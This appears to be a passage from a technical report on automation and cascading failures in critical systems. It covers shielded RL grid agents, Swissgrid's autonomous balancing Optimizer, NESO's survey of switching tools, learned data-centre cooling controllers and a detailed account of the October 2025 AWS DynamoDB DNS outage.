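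If both the proposed action and doing nothing would lead to an overload, a better shield would search for an action that relieves it. It could also apply the N-1 check that Lehna and colleagues added to their Tutor.

The hierarchical agent hardly ever triggered the shield, so its advantage over the shielded plain agent must come mostly from its policy. Malik did not report how that policy performed during outages without the shield. The plain agent was also unusually weak, averaging only 164 steps without any forced outages, while an agent that did nothing averaged 847 steps in Zetto's tests on the same kind of grid. According to Malik's appendix, the agents could only disconnect a line or do nothing, although the main text lists more actions. With only those two options, a poor policy can easily do more harm than good.

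Malik then ran agents trained on the small grid on a larger one without retraining. All of them, including plain RL with no shield, survived the full 200 steps. Since 200 steps is less than 17 hours, the test is weak evidence of how they would perform over a week or a month.

### Errors in the agent's readings

Grid2Op gives an agent the complete state of the grid, but measurements in a real control room can be noisy, late, missing or false. Researchers can test how such faults affect a trained agent by altering the readings it receives while leaving the simulated grid unchanged. They then compare its actions, and how long it keeps the grid running, with the results on true readings. The errors can be random, to represent ordinary sensor noise, or chosen to do the most damage, to represent a worst case such as a cyberattack.

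Small errors matter most near a decision boundary. If an agent acts only when a line appears to have reached 95 per cent of its limit, it will do nothing about a line at 97 per cent that appears to be at 93. When the agent rates two actions almost equally, a small error can change which one it picks. This does no harm if both would relieve the overload, but could cause a blackout if only one would.

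Simulating an action before taking it will not catch a mistake caused by false readings if the simulation starts from the same readings. Control rooms use state estimation to reconcile many measurements with the physics of the grid, which can expose a reading that does not fit the others. Both the agent and the simulation would work better if they started from the estimated state.

Giving the agent fewer inputs might also help. In the tests by van der Sar and colleagues without an opponent, PPO agents that observed only line loads completed 92.8 per cent of episodes, against 78.6 per cent for agents that also observed power flows and the grid's layout. Zetto and colleagues found that training was fastest and most stable with line loads alone. An agent with fewer inputs has fewer readings that could be wrong, but also less information to offset a wrong one. These experiments used accurate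 readings, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

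## Swissgrid's autopilot and the tools that still only advise

The contest agents run a simulated grid. On a real one, the Swiss transmission system operator, Swissgrid, has let software act autonomously since spring 2025. Its Optimizer buys balancing energy, the extra generation or consumption that keeps supply equal to demand, but does not reroute power. On most grids, people still decide how to switch lines and substations, and the software for that task mainly gives advice.

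### Three layers of reserve

Swissgrid owns no power plants, so it pays other companies to raise or lower their output when supply and demand don't match. Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland* describes three layers of reserve that take over from one another in sequence.

| Reserve | Time to take effect after a failure | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 30 seconds | Power plants react to the grid's frequency |
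| Secondary | 5 minutes | Swissgrid's automatic signal, sent every second |
| Tertiary | 15 minutes | An order from Swissgrid for a 15-minute block |

Tertiary energy is generally cheaper than secondary energy, but Swissgrid has to order it before it knows how large the imbalance will be. Operators used to make this decision by hand. Steiner writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that they had the data they needed but often no time to analyse it.

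### A forecast followed by a calculation

Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) describes the Optimizer's two steps. A machine-learning model forecasts the national imbalance, then an optimisation program chooses the cheapest mix of reserves to cover it. Only the forecast is learned from data. The reserves are chosen by calculation rather than by a policy trained through trial and error. *Active Balancing Meeting* (Loser, 2026) adds that the forecast extends up to 120 minutes ahead and that the second step accounts for stability and risk as well as price.

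Suppose the model forecasts a shortfall of 200 MW for the next quarter of an hour, or 50 MWh. If tertiary energy costs €100 per MWh and secondary energy €250, ordering tertiary energy in advance costs €5,000, while leaving the shortfall to the secondary reserve costs €12,500. If the real shortfall is only 140 MW, or 35 MWh, the secondary reserve has to absorb the surplus of 15 MWh. At €50 per MWh, that adds €750 and brings the total to €5,750, but waiting would have cost €8,750. Ordering early can therefore save money even when the forecast is fairly inaccurate.

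### From master's theses to autopilot

The idea came from several master's theses. Swissgrid began a trial version in November 2023 and put the Optimizer into the control room as an advisory tool in May 2024. Operators were sceptical. They had been activating balancing energy for decades and asked why a machine should do it better. Steiner reports that they hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help in the control room, who raised the usage rate until the automated version was ready.

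Swissgrid started designing that version in January 2025 and had it running by May (the *Balancing Roadmap* gives April). The software now sends its orders without a person approving each one. Steiner says the teams agreed at a joint meeting simply to try it, with management's attention and a shared goal of using the Optimizer as much as possible. He does not mention any accuracy it had to reach first.

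Advisory mode is usually the cautious choice, but here it gave busy operators another task. It also produced less evidence than it might have, because operators who rarely consult a tool have few chances to compare its advice with their own decisions.

### What changed in the first months

In November 2025, Swissgrid reported that the Optimizer carried out 96 per cent of balancing activations. The average error of the imbalance forecast was 51 MW, against 81 MW when operators were in charge. Projected annual costs fell 23 per cent, from €256 million to €198 million.

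Most of the saving came from using less secondary energy. Secondary activations fell by about 28 per cent, while activations of the slower, cheaper reserves rose by about 26 per cent. Counter-activations, in which Swissgrid pays for energy in one direction to cancel energy it has already bought in the other, rose by about 10 per cent. Swissgrid accepts these as a consequence of ordering early.

These are the company's own figures, and the costs are projections. Swissgrid attributes the 2025 drop in extreme activations partly to better solar forecasts from energy suppliers, which would also have made the remaining imbalance easier to predict. It is therefore uncertain how much of the 23 per cent is due to the Optimizer.

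### When traders balance the grid too

The pricing rules around the Optimizer changed on 1 January 2026. Until then, energy suppliers and traders paid a penalty for departing from their schedules, even when doing so helped the grid. They now earn money if a departure helps the grid and lose money if it makes the imbalance worse.

Swissgrid foresaw that the Optimizer and traders might both correct the same shortage. If the country is 100 MW short, the Optimizer may order 100 MW while a trader who expects this supplies another 100 MW, leaving a surplus of 100 MW. Each response is sensible alone, as with the retries and queues that Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied in online services. The forecasting model's two years of training data came from a period when traders had no reason to react this way. A model trained only on recent data would predict their reactions better but forecast less accurately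 the rest of the time.

Loser describes three changes that Swissgrid had made by June 2026. The software now picks the most accurate of several models, one model specialises in recent patterns, and the optimisation allows for uncertainty so that the secondary reserve has fewer large errors to correct.

The feared overshoot did not make large imbalances more common. ElCom, the Swiss regulator, counted 531 quarter-hours in 2025 in which the imbalance exceeded 500 MW, but only 13 between 1 January and 7 June 2026 (Egli, 2026, *Meeting BGM Expertengruppe 2026*). It attributes the drop to the new prices. Loser reports that the prices also helped to cut the demand for balancing energy by about 40 per cent, so the savings of 2026 are poor evidence for the Optimizer itself.

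The remaining imbalance is more erratic. It changes direction 23.5 times a day instead of 19.7, and its correlation with its own earlier values has fallen from 0.85 to 0.72. For a simple forecast based only on an earlier value, the typical error is

σ√(1 − ρ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the imbalance and ρ is that correlation. ElCom gives σ as 176.5 MW for 2025 and 106 MW for 2026 up to June. The typical error would then have fallen from about 93 MW to 74 MW. This is a rough estimate, since the two sets of figures may not cover the same periods, but it suggests that the imbalance became harder to predict relative to its size and easier in megawatts.

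About a quarter of the volume that traders contribute to active balancing makes the imbalance worse. Their positions can add up to unpredictable swings of more than 150 MW, which happen every week. Loser warns that these swings can make matters worse when the secondary reserve is already fully active. Swissgrid has designed a scoring system to identify traders who persistently do harm, and may exclude them from active balancing for 3 to 12 months.

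The Optimizer also depends on the positions that traders declare, which it receives one minute after each quarter-hour. Egli reports that companies often declared internal trades late or not at all, which distorted the overall picture. More training would not have fixed this error, because it was in the data the model received. Since 23 June 2026, Swissgrid has compared the declarations with the power exchange's records 15 minutes before delivery and used the exchange's figures where they differ.

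### Limits and manual control

Operators still check the Optimizer's results regularly, and Swissgrid has added alarms, dashboards and joint training. *Optimizer Autopilot*, Swissgrid's public description of the product, gives neither a cap on how much energy the software may order nor a procedure for returning to manual control, and the slides and roadmap don't either.

The market limits each tertiary bid to 100 MW for 15 minutes, though the software can accept several bids at once. Operators handled the other 4 per cent of activations in 2025, so a manual route evidently remained. If the Optimizer stopped, the secondary reserve would keep responding to its automatic signal, and operators could presumably order tertiary energy by hand as they did before. This would cost more but give them time.

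### Why switching is harder to hand over

Balancing suits automation because mistakes are usually small and short. A bad order expires after a quarter of an hour. Its effect appears in the measured imbalance within minutes, and the secondary reserve corrects it in the meantime. The primary reserve provides further backup. It totals 3,450 MW across continental Europe, while the largest Swiss imbalance in the first four months of 2026 was 595 MW. An order that is slightly wrong also does little harm. If Switzerland needs 200 MW and the Optimizer orders 190 MW, the secondary reserve has to supply only the remaining 10 MW.

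These protections weaken if the forecast is wrong in the same direction for hours. Each order expires, but the software replaces it with another bad one, and the secondary reserve stays in use correcting them. If a large power plant then fails, that reserve may have little capacity left to cover the loss.

Switching has no comparable margin. Opening a circuit breaker can overload another line badly enough to trip it before anyone can react, and closing the breaker again will not restore any lines that have tripped in the meantime. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), warns that the best set of switching actions may bring none of the expected benefit if only some of them are carried out. An autonomous controller would therefore need a safe response to a breaker that sticks halfway through a switching plan.

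The contest agents also face a larger decision than the Optimizer, which mainly has to choose an amount of energy for each quarter-hour. An agent for the larger contest grid chooses among about 67,000 arrangements of substations.

### What NESO found in other control rooms

NESO published its survey in December 2025, after interviews with nine transmission system operators and six software companies. It found that 13 operators had topology tools partly developed and in operation. Most of the tools help planners prepare for the same day or the next. A support team typically runs the simulations and then advises the control room. Only a handful of operators had begun to use machine learning, so most of the tools search for good layouts with conventional mathematics.

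The largest saving was at MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States. NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2025) credits a tool from the company NewGrid with saving MISO $100 million in congestion costs, the extra costs when full lines prevent the cheapest power from reaching customers. NESO gives no period for this figure, so the yearly saving cannot be calculated.

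NESO estimates that a tool able to combine two or three switching actions would save 1 to 3 per cent of Britain's balancing costs, and puts the saving at £75 million a year. Balancing cost £2,506 million in 2023/24, so £75 million is the top of that range and the bottom is about £25 million. Academic studies report savings of up to 50 per cent in congestion costs, but these require long computations and more simultaneous switching than a control room could carry out.

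NESO found no tool that handles all three of the main limits on a grid automatically, accurately and at scale:

- thermal limits, which cap the power a line can carry without overheating
- voltage limits
- stability limits, which keep generators in step with one another after a fault

The software companies have concentrated on thermal limits, mostly using the DC approximation that the line-switching studies also used. Its results are typically within 1 or 2 per cent of the full calculation, but NESO puts the upper limit on the error at about 25 per cent. Many tools run the full equations afterwards as a check. Solving them throughout would take about 18 times as long on a network the size of Britain's.

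A switching action can relieve one limit while pushing the grid closer to another. In Spain, reconnecting ten lines helped to damp oscillations but raised the voltage. A tool that considered only thermal limits could recommend reconnecting those lines without warning of the voltage rise, so somebody would have to check the voltage separately.

One entry in NESO's survey suggests more autonomy. The survey's list of the best features on the market includes "automated execution" for 95 per cent of switching actions, guided by rules that operators define. It is unclear whether this means operating real breakers or running the studies automatically. NESO concludes elsewhere that current tools are still confined to test environments or limited control-room support, and that none is fully integrated with the systems operators use to monitor and control equipment.

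NESO aims to have a first version of its own by March 2028, if it secures the funding. It would cover thermal limits across the whole British grid, and a support team would help the control room use it. NESO would add voltage and stability later, in a programme that runs until April 2036. It estimates that full automation would cost £50 million to £100 million.

### Whether people take the advice

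The Dutch transmission system operator, TenneT, has a tool called GridOptions that proposes grid layouts to relieve the next day's congestion. NESO cites it as an example of optimising switching over several periods together. The best layout at noon may be a poor one by evening, and each change adds a chance of something going wrong, so a planner might prefer a layout that is second best all day. Working a day ahead also gives operators time, rarely available in an emergency, to check the advice with other software.

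AI4REALNET, a European research project, studies how people and AI can share decisions in power grids, railways and air traffic control. In practice, a grid company needs to know whether a person in the control room would catch a bad recommendation. What Swissgrid and NESO have published does not answer this, because it covers operators' willingness to use a tool rather than their ability to judge its advice. Swissgrid's operators mostly ignored the advisory version of the Optimizer, while the operators in NESO's survey were open to AI that helped with their work.

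An overall acceptance rate would not show how well operators catch bad recommendations. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are good and 10 would overload a line. One operator accepts all 100. Another accepts 80 of the good ones and rejects the other 20 recommendations. Both make the right decision 90 times, but the first causes ten overloads and the second causes none. A useful trial would deliberately include wrong recommendations, record how often operators accepted them, and compare the results with those of operators who had no tool. It would also have to run long enough for operators to start trusting the tool, since they probably check its first recommendations more carefully than later ones.

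### Reserves, congestion and cascades

Neither Swissgrid's results nor NESO's survey measures cascades. The closest measure is the fall in secondary activations. Swissgrid reports that the Optimizer has made more of the secondary reserve available, which should help the grid absorb the sudden loss of a power plant. To test this, Swissgrid could publish how much of that reserve was free when failures occurred, before and after it introduced the autopilot. A yearly average would not be enough, because the reserve matters most in the few hours when it is nearly exhausted.

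Supply can also match demand across the country while one line is overloaded. The extra power that the Optimizer buys travels over the same network as the rest, but Swissgrid's published results do not cover the Optimizer's effect on line loads.

The evidence for topology tools is mainly financial. NESO states that MISO's tool also increased reliability but gives no figure. Relieving congestion can make a grid safer by taking load off its fullest lines. It can also let more cheap power through until those lines are full again. Customers then pay less, but the grid has no more spare capacity than before. An operator could find out which had happened by recording how heavily the lines were loaded after each recommendation and simulating the failure of one or two of them. If the savings also persuaded a grid company to postpone new lines, Dobson and colleagues' argument about missed upgrades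 would apply.

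## Learned cooling control in data centres

Swissgrid's operators hardly used the Optimizer while it only gave advice, partly because following the advice took time. Google's data-centre staff had complained years earlier that following software's recommendations for cooling settings took time too, and by 2018 Google had let the software act on its own. Companies mostly judge such controllers by the energy they save, but how long the servers can keep running after the cooling fails matters more for cascades.

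### How a cooling fault stops computers

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. In a typical large data centre, chillers and cooling towers produce cold water, which air-cooling units use to cool the air they blow into the aisles in front of the servers. If these machines stop, the servers heat the room until they shut down to protect themselves. FMLink's *Report looks at impact of power outages on data centers* (2007) describes a study in which servers shut down after 3 minutes and 9 seconds at 5 kW per cabinet, and in less than a minute at 10 kW. The study is old and a seller of backup power commissioned it, but cabinets of AI servers now often draw several times as much power.

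The work may then move to other halls or sites, where it produces heat. Halls without enough spare cooling can overheat in turn, like the power lines in the earlier three-line example. Operators can prevent this by dropping some of the work. When a fault in one uninterruptible power supply stopped all the chillers and water pumps at Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), staff began turning off servers to reduce the heat. The cloud company CoreWeave also powered down servers during a cooling fault on 20 November 2026, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026).

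In November 2025 a cooling failure halted trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CME rents space in a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, owned by CyrusOne. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports that on 26 November staff and contractors did not follow the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and that this overloaded the cooling system. CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 the next morning, according to Bloomberg Law's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME says that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and that several chillers eventually failed.

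*Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that the temperature inside the data centre passed 38°C despite the cold weather. The failure spread from the cooling towers to the chillers and then to the servers. CME announced the halt at 8:41 p.m. local time, more than 16 hours after the first warning, and trading stayed down for about ten hours. The exchange had a backup site near New York but did not switch to it because, based on the information it had, it expected a short outage.

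Published accounts attribute the outage to people and old equipment, and mention no learned controller. According to Carrier Management (2025), the site did not automate critical functions, and industry executives warned against running without automatic temperature controls or systems that can override human lapses. The fault took many hours to develop, so even a controller following a simple written rule would have had time to act.

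### From recommendations to control at Google

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to data centre operators. The operators carried out the recommendations by hand and found that this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's successor. Every five minutes the software collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings, and the software picks the combination that uses the least energy within the safety limits. By August 2018 it was controlling the cooling in several data centres directly while operators supervised.

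Google listed eight safeguards, which overlap somewhat:

- The software estimates its uncertainty about each action and discards those in which it has little confidence.
- It checks its chosen action against limits set by the operators, and the local control system then checks the action against its own limits.
- Continuous monitoring looks for broken limits, and the data centre and the cloud software stay in constant contact.
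- If the software breaks a limit, the system switches automatically to a neutral state, with a gradual transfer to avoid sudden changes.
- The older written rules serve as a fallback controller.
- Operators can override any action or leave AI control at any time.

Google also accepted smaller savings by restricting the software to a narrower range of settings than it could have used. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range later. The energy needed per unit of cooling was 12 per cent below its historical level at launch and about 30 per cent below it nine months later. Because Google compared the sites with their own past, changes in weather or equipment may explain part of the improvement.

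*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed RL, because the public evidence might equally fit predictive control. A later team from DeepMind and Google calls its own RL algorithm similar to the data-centre one, and published much more detail, including a proper comparison with written rules.

### Two live trials in commercial buildings

For *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues worked with Trane, which makes building-management systems. Their two sites were a chiller plant serving several university buildings and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, so neither was a data centre.

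Every five minutes the agent considered up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 limited quantities over the next 15 minutes. For a quantity with an upper limit u, the agent kept a combination only if

μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the water must stay below 7.2°C and the average prediction is 7.0°C. The agent accepts the combination if σ is 0.1°C, but rejects it if the networks disagree more and σ is 0.3°C. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of decisions it tried a promising but less certain one to gather data.

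For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the agent and Trane's written rules. The researchers dropped the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects did not count towards the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site. Both controllers sometimes broke the limits on measured quantities, about equally often.

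This is a stronger comparison than Google's. Trane had also tuned its rules before the trial, so the agent might save more in an average building. The savings were smaller when the weather was hot and demand was high, which is also when the plant had the least spare capacity.

Luo and colleagues describe several practical problems:

- The written rules had rarely varied their settings, so a network could predict the old records well while ignoring the settings altogether. The team eventually trained only on data from the agent's own control, although it had about ten times as much from the rules.
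- Facility managers had never had to write down every limit. The team ended up with 59 limits on actions and 24 on measured quantities, and some combinations left the agent with no permitted action.
- Sensors drifted, stuck or jumped when somebody recalibrated them.
- Turning a chiller on or off had effects that lasted for hours, so the team gave that decision to a written rule.

The plants returned to Trane's rules if the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Both teams could also switch the agent off, and a person at Trane then had to re-enable it.

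### Learning from simulators and old records

Luo's agent improved by trial and error on working equipment. Meta (2022) considered this too risky in a data centre, where one miscalculation could cut the power, so it built a simulator of its sites' heat and cooling. Meta (2024) describes the controller it trained in that simulator. Each simulation starts from real past conditions and tests different airflows, and the controller learns to copy the ones with the best results.

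Since 2021 Meta's controller has directly set the airflow in a pilot region. Over the next couple of years it cut the supply fans' energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average. Meta reports that temperatures never left their permitted range. By September 2024 the company had begun to extend the method to its other existing data centres.

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a cooling policy without a simulator, using 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China. They added knowledge of which cooling units affect which sensors, and a constraint based on the physics of heat, to help the policy cope with conditions that were rare in the records. The operator first let the policy control four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, then six, then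 all.

The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. Relative to the servers' energy use, the cooling units inside the rooms used 14 to 21 per cent less energy, and the cold aisles stayed below their 25°C limit. That percentage excludes the chillers. In the best test in the second room, the units' energy use fell from about 6.0 to 4.9 per cent of the servers', a saving of roughly 1 per cent of the servers' consumption. The policy also opened the water valves slightly wider, which may have slightly increased the chillers' load. The researchers compared periods with similar server loads, but some were months apart.

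Newer work has added more evidence from simulation than from live data centres. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, report savings of up to 4.09 per cent, measured in a digital twin (a simulator matched to a real data centre). *LC-Opt* (2025) provides a simulated test for controllers of liquid cooling and proposes a path to live use that includes shadow mode and then supervised control of less critical equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews the field and finds that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

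### How saving energy can use up thermal margin

Thermal margin is the gap between the current temperature and the one at which servers shut down. Warmer supply air usually saves energy, but it also narrows this gap. The time left after a complete loss of cooling is roughly

t = C(T_max − T_supply)/P,

where C is the heat needed to warm the room and its equipment by one degree, T_max is the shutdown temperature, T_supply is the starting temperature and P is the servers' power.

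Suppose C is 6,000 kilojoules per degree, all cooling stops at once, the heat spreads evenly and the servers keep working at full power. With 500 kW of servers, the room warms by 5°C a minute. Equinix's *Top 3 Myths about Data Center Operating Temperatures* (2025) gives maximum operating temperatures of 35°C for one Dell AI server and 30°C for two from NVIDIA. If the servers shut down at those temperatures, they would run for the following times after cooling stops.

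| Server power | Shutdown temperature | Supply air at 20°C | Supply air at 25°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kW | 35°C | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 500 kW | 30°C | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1,000 kW | 35°C | 1.5 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1,000 kW | 30°C | 1 minute | 30 seconds |

According to FMLink, restoring full cooling usually takes two to three minutes. If it takes two and a half, the room in the first row avoids overheating with supply air at 20°C but not at 25°C. An energy meter would show the energy saved by using warmer air, but not the greater risk of overheating.

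Real rooms heat less evenly, and cooler air may help less than this. According to Upsite's *Understanding the Relationship between Uptime and IT Intake Temperatures*, cooler air adds 20 seconds at about 2.7 kW of servers per square metre, but only two or three seconds at 4.8 kW. Keeping the fans on backup power helps far more, extending the time from ten seconds to five minutes at 3.8 kW per square metre.

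A reward function can include a temperature limit and still put almost no price on margin. For each cold-aisle sensor, Zhan and colleagues subtract a multiple of

ln(1 + e^(T − T_limit)),

where T is the measured temperature and T_limit is 25°C. Warming the aisle from 24 to 26°C adds 1 to this term, but warming it from 20 to 22°C adds only 0.04. Unless other terms intervene, the policy therefore has little reason to keep the aisle at 20°C if 22°C saves energy. On a test installation with 22 servers, two competing learned controllers used less energy but broke the temperature limit.

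Their own policy did not need to use up this margin. In the live rooms it saved energy, mostly by running the fans more slowly, and slightly lowered the cold-aisle temperature. Slower fans can speed up again if a neighbouring unit fails, but valves that are already further open have less room to respond.

Luo's agent used up a margin that its operators may not have known they had. The supply water had a limit of 45°F (7.2°C), but one chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor. When that chiller was set to 45°F, the main sensor therefore measured its water at 43°F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor's reading up to the limit. This was a legitimate saving if the main sensor was right, but it removed a real safety margin if the main sensor was the faulty one.

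Switching off spare machines can also save energy. In Luo's data, two chillers used more power than one when the buildings needed about 700 kW of cooling, but less than one when they needed 2,800 kW. At the lower demand, an energy target therefore favours running a single chiller, and if it fails there is no cooling until another starts. The N-1 rule exists to prevent this situation on a power grid. Saving energy can also mean spreading the cooling over more machines, as Google's operators learned from their software. Each machine then has more capacity to cover for another.

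### When equipment fails

The live trials measured energy and whether temperatures or other quantities stayed within limits. Luo, Meta and Zhan report no test of deliberately stopping a chiller, pump or fan, and Gamble and Gao give no results from such a test at Google. Zhan's group tested sharp changes in server load, and Meta trained on simulated conditions its sites had not yet met, but neither reports how its controller handled broken equipment. So nobody has shown whether these controllers make thermal cascades smaller or larger.

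A sudden, complete loss of cooling would leave learned controllers little chance to respond. Google's, Luo's and Zhan's controllers act every five minutes, which is longer than any of the times in the example. The servers could shut down before the next decision, so the controller would mainly affect the outcome through the temperature and spare capacity it had left beforehand. A fallback controller would start from the same conditions. Slower faults, such as the loss of one cooling unit out of eleven, would give a learned controller time to help or to make things worse.

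Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make decisions in data centres fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024, largely because operators had become more aware that it could introduce new points of failure. An operator could examine that risk with a digital twin by stopping a simulated chiller or pump at many different moments and recording how long the servers had before overheating, both under the learned controller's settings and under the written rules. The shortest times would matter more than the average. The operator would also need to check the twin against real equipment failures, since Zhang's group matched theirs to historical operating data and reports its accuracy only on that data.

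The operator could then give the controller a minimum survival time as well as a maximum temperature. In the example, with 500 kW of servers and a 35°C limit, the supply air must be no warmer than 22.5°C for the room to survive two and a half minutes. If the servers draw only 300 kW at night, the room heats more slowly, so the controller could save energy by supplying air at 27.5°C. At 1,000 kW the air would have to start at 10°C, which is impractical, so the operator would instead need stored cold water or backup power for the cooling.

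## The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the leading cloud provider, had an outage that began in Northern Virginia late on 19 October 2025. AWS's own automation had deleted the address of one of its main databases, so other computers could no longer find the database, although the servers kept running. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but problems elsewhere in the region lasted another twelve hours.

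Fortune (2025) describes this region as the biggest and oldest cloud hub in the United States. Gergely's newsletter article *What caused the large AWS outage?* lists Signal, Slack and Zoom among the services that failed or had trouble. AWS published its own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). Craig Howard, an engineer on the database team, later gave more detail in a talk, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. All AWS times below are Pacific.

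### A Planner and three Enactors

The database, DynamoDB, runs behind hundreds of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. To connect, a customer's computer looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical address of a load balancer. Software constantly updates the DNS records as Amazon adds capacity or moves traffic away from faults.

A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan listing which ones to use and what share of traffic each should receive. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, carry out the plans by updating Amazon's DNS service, Route 53. Each copy runs in a different availability zone (a separate group of data centres), so updates can continue if one zone fails.

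The Enactors use locks to take turns. An Enactor needs the lock for a DNS name before it can change that name's records, and it waits and retries if another Enactor holds the lock. Other AWS teams store such locks in DynamoDB, but DynamoDB's own repair system could not depend on DynamoDB, so its locks are DNS records too.

An Enactor builds a complete new set of records for each plan and then points the public name at it. Older sets remain for a while so that engineers can go back to them, and a clean-up step deletes those that are many versions out of date.

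### How the address came to be empty

The fault was a race condition, an error that occurs only when several programs act in an unlucky order. The following sequence shows how it happened, using made-up plan numbers.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in force, number 109. It is, so A starts updating the database's various DNS names. It does not repeat the check.
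2. A finds the lock taken several times in a row, which Howard called very unusual, and falls behind. Enactor B meanwhile installs newer plans and reaches number 145.
3. B finishes plan 145 and starts its clean-up, looking for plans far older than that.
4. A finally gets the lock and points the main public name at plan 110, replacing plan 145.
5. B's clean-up deletes plan 110, which is now the live one.

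From 11:48 PM, anyone who looked up the database received a valid reply with no addresses in it.

The next update should have repaired this within moments, but every update failed. Each update also sets a rollback record, which points to the most recently active plan, and Route 53 makes both changes or neither. With the active plan gone, the code had nothing to point the rollback record at. Running three Enactors protected AWS against losing a machine, but not against this failure, because all three ran the same code and needed the same missing plan.

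*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) reproduces the fault in a formal model, a mathematical description of a system that lets a computer check every possible order of events. The fault could not occur when an Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted step. It appeared once other Enactors could act between those steps. AWS had no formal model of this system before the outage, but engineers built one afterwards and found that the original design was correct and that later changes had introduced the race condition. A model made at the design stage would therefore not have revealed it, as noted on the blog Surfing Complexity (2025).

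Checking the plan's age in the same transaction as the write would have removed the gap between the check and the write. The locks already work this way. Each batch of changes starts by deleting the expected lock record, and the whole batch fails if that record has changed. A record of the current plan number could be checked in the same way. A's batch would then fail because the record would contain 145 instead of the expected 109.

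### Why the repair took more than two hours

An unrelated network fault began in the same minute. Gergely (2025) interviewed one of the responders for *How AWS deals with a major outage* and reports that AWS's automated triage suggested the network as the cause, and that the team investigated it until 12:26 AM. Howard's team alone had hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly to the cause, but the team took 15 minutes to find it among the rest.

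By 12:38 the engineers knew the DNS records were wrong. Many of their repair tools needed a working Enactor, and the engineers had never had to overwrite these records by hand. At 1:15 they forced the right addresses into Amazon's internal network. They then stopped the automation so it could not interfere, and replaced the broken public record by 2:25. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as stored copies of the empty reply expired.

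### Leases that expired before they were finished

AWS rents out virtual servers through a service called EC2. A management system keeps a time-limited record, called a lease, for each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. Those checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases gradually ran out while the database was unreachable. Existing virtual servers kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on physical servers whose leases had run out.

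At 2:25 AM the management system began to re-establish the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and it queued further attempts. The system stopped making progress, a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

AWS gives no figures, but suppose the system can process 100 attempts a minute, each attempt expires after five minutes, and 10,000 servers need leases at once. The first 500 succeed. The other 9,500 expire, and the system queues new attempts for those servers. If it does not discard the expired attempts, it needs 95 minutes to work through them. By then the second round has expired too, and many more rounds are queued behind it. If the system had admitted only 80 attempts a minute from the start, it would have finished in about two hours.

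AWS had no recovery procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 and began restarting selected machines in the management system. The restarts cleared the backlog in the machines' queues, which the limit alone would have left in place, and the limit reduced the risk that the queues would fill up again. Every server had a lease by 5:28.

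The database had been working for three hours by then, so this part of the outage fits the definition of a metastable failure. Aleksey Charapko, whose research group helped to identify such failures, had suspected one when Payette (2025) interviewed him for *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*.

### Health checks that removed healthy capacity

Restoring the leases sent hours of delayed changes all at once to another system, Network Manager, which sends each new virtual server the settings it needs to communicate. By 6:21 Network Manager had fallen behind, and new virtual servers were starting without a working network connection.

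AWS's Network Load Balancer uses automatic health checks to take faulty machines out of service. The checking system brought new virtual servers into use before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the machines being checked were healthy. The results alternated between fail and pass, so the software kept removing machines from DNS and putting them back. This extra work slowed the checking system, and the delayed checks triggered automatic failover, which stops sending traffic to an entire availability zone.

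The effect is the same as in the earlier example of three power lines. An application running at 60 per cent of capacity in each of three zones can lose one zone, but if failover removes two, nearly half of all requests fail.

At 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover and brought all the healthy capacity back into service. AWS reports that this resolved the connection errors. Network settings were still slow to propagate until 10:36, so the errors seem to have come mainly from the failover rather than the original delay.

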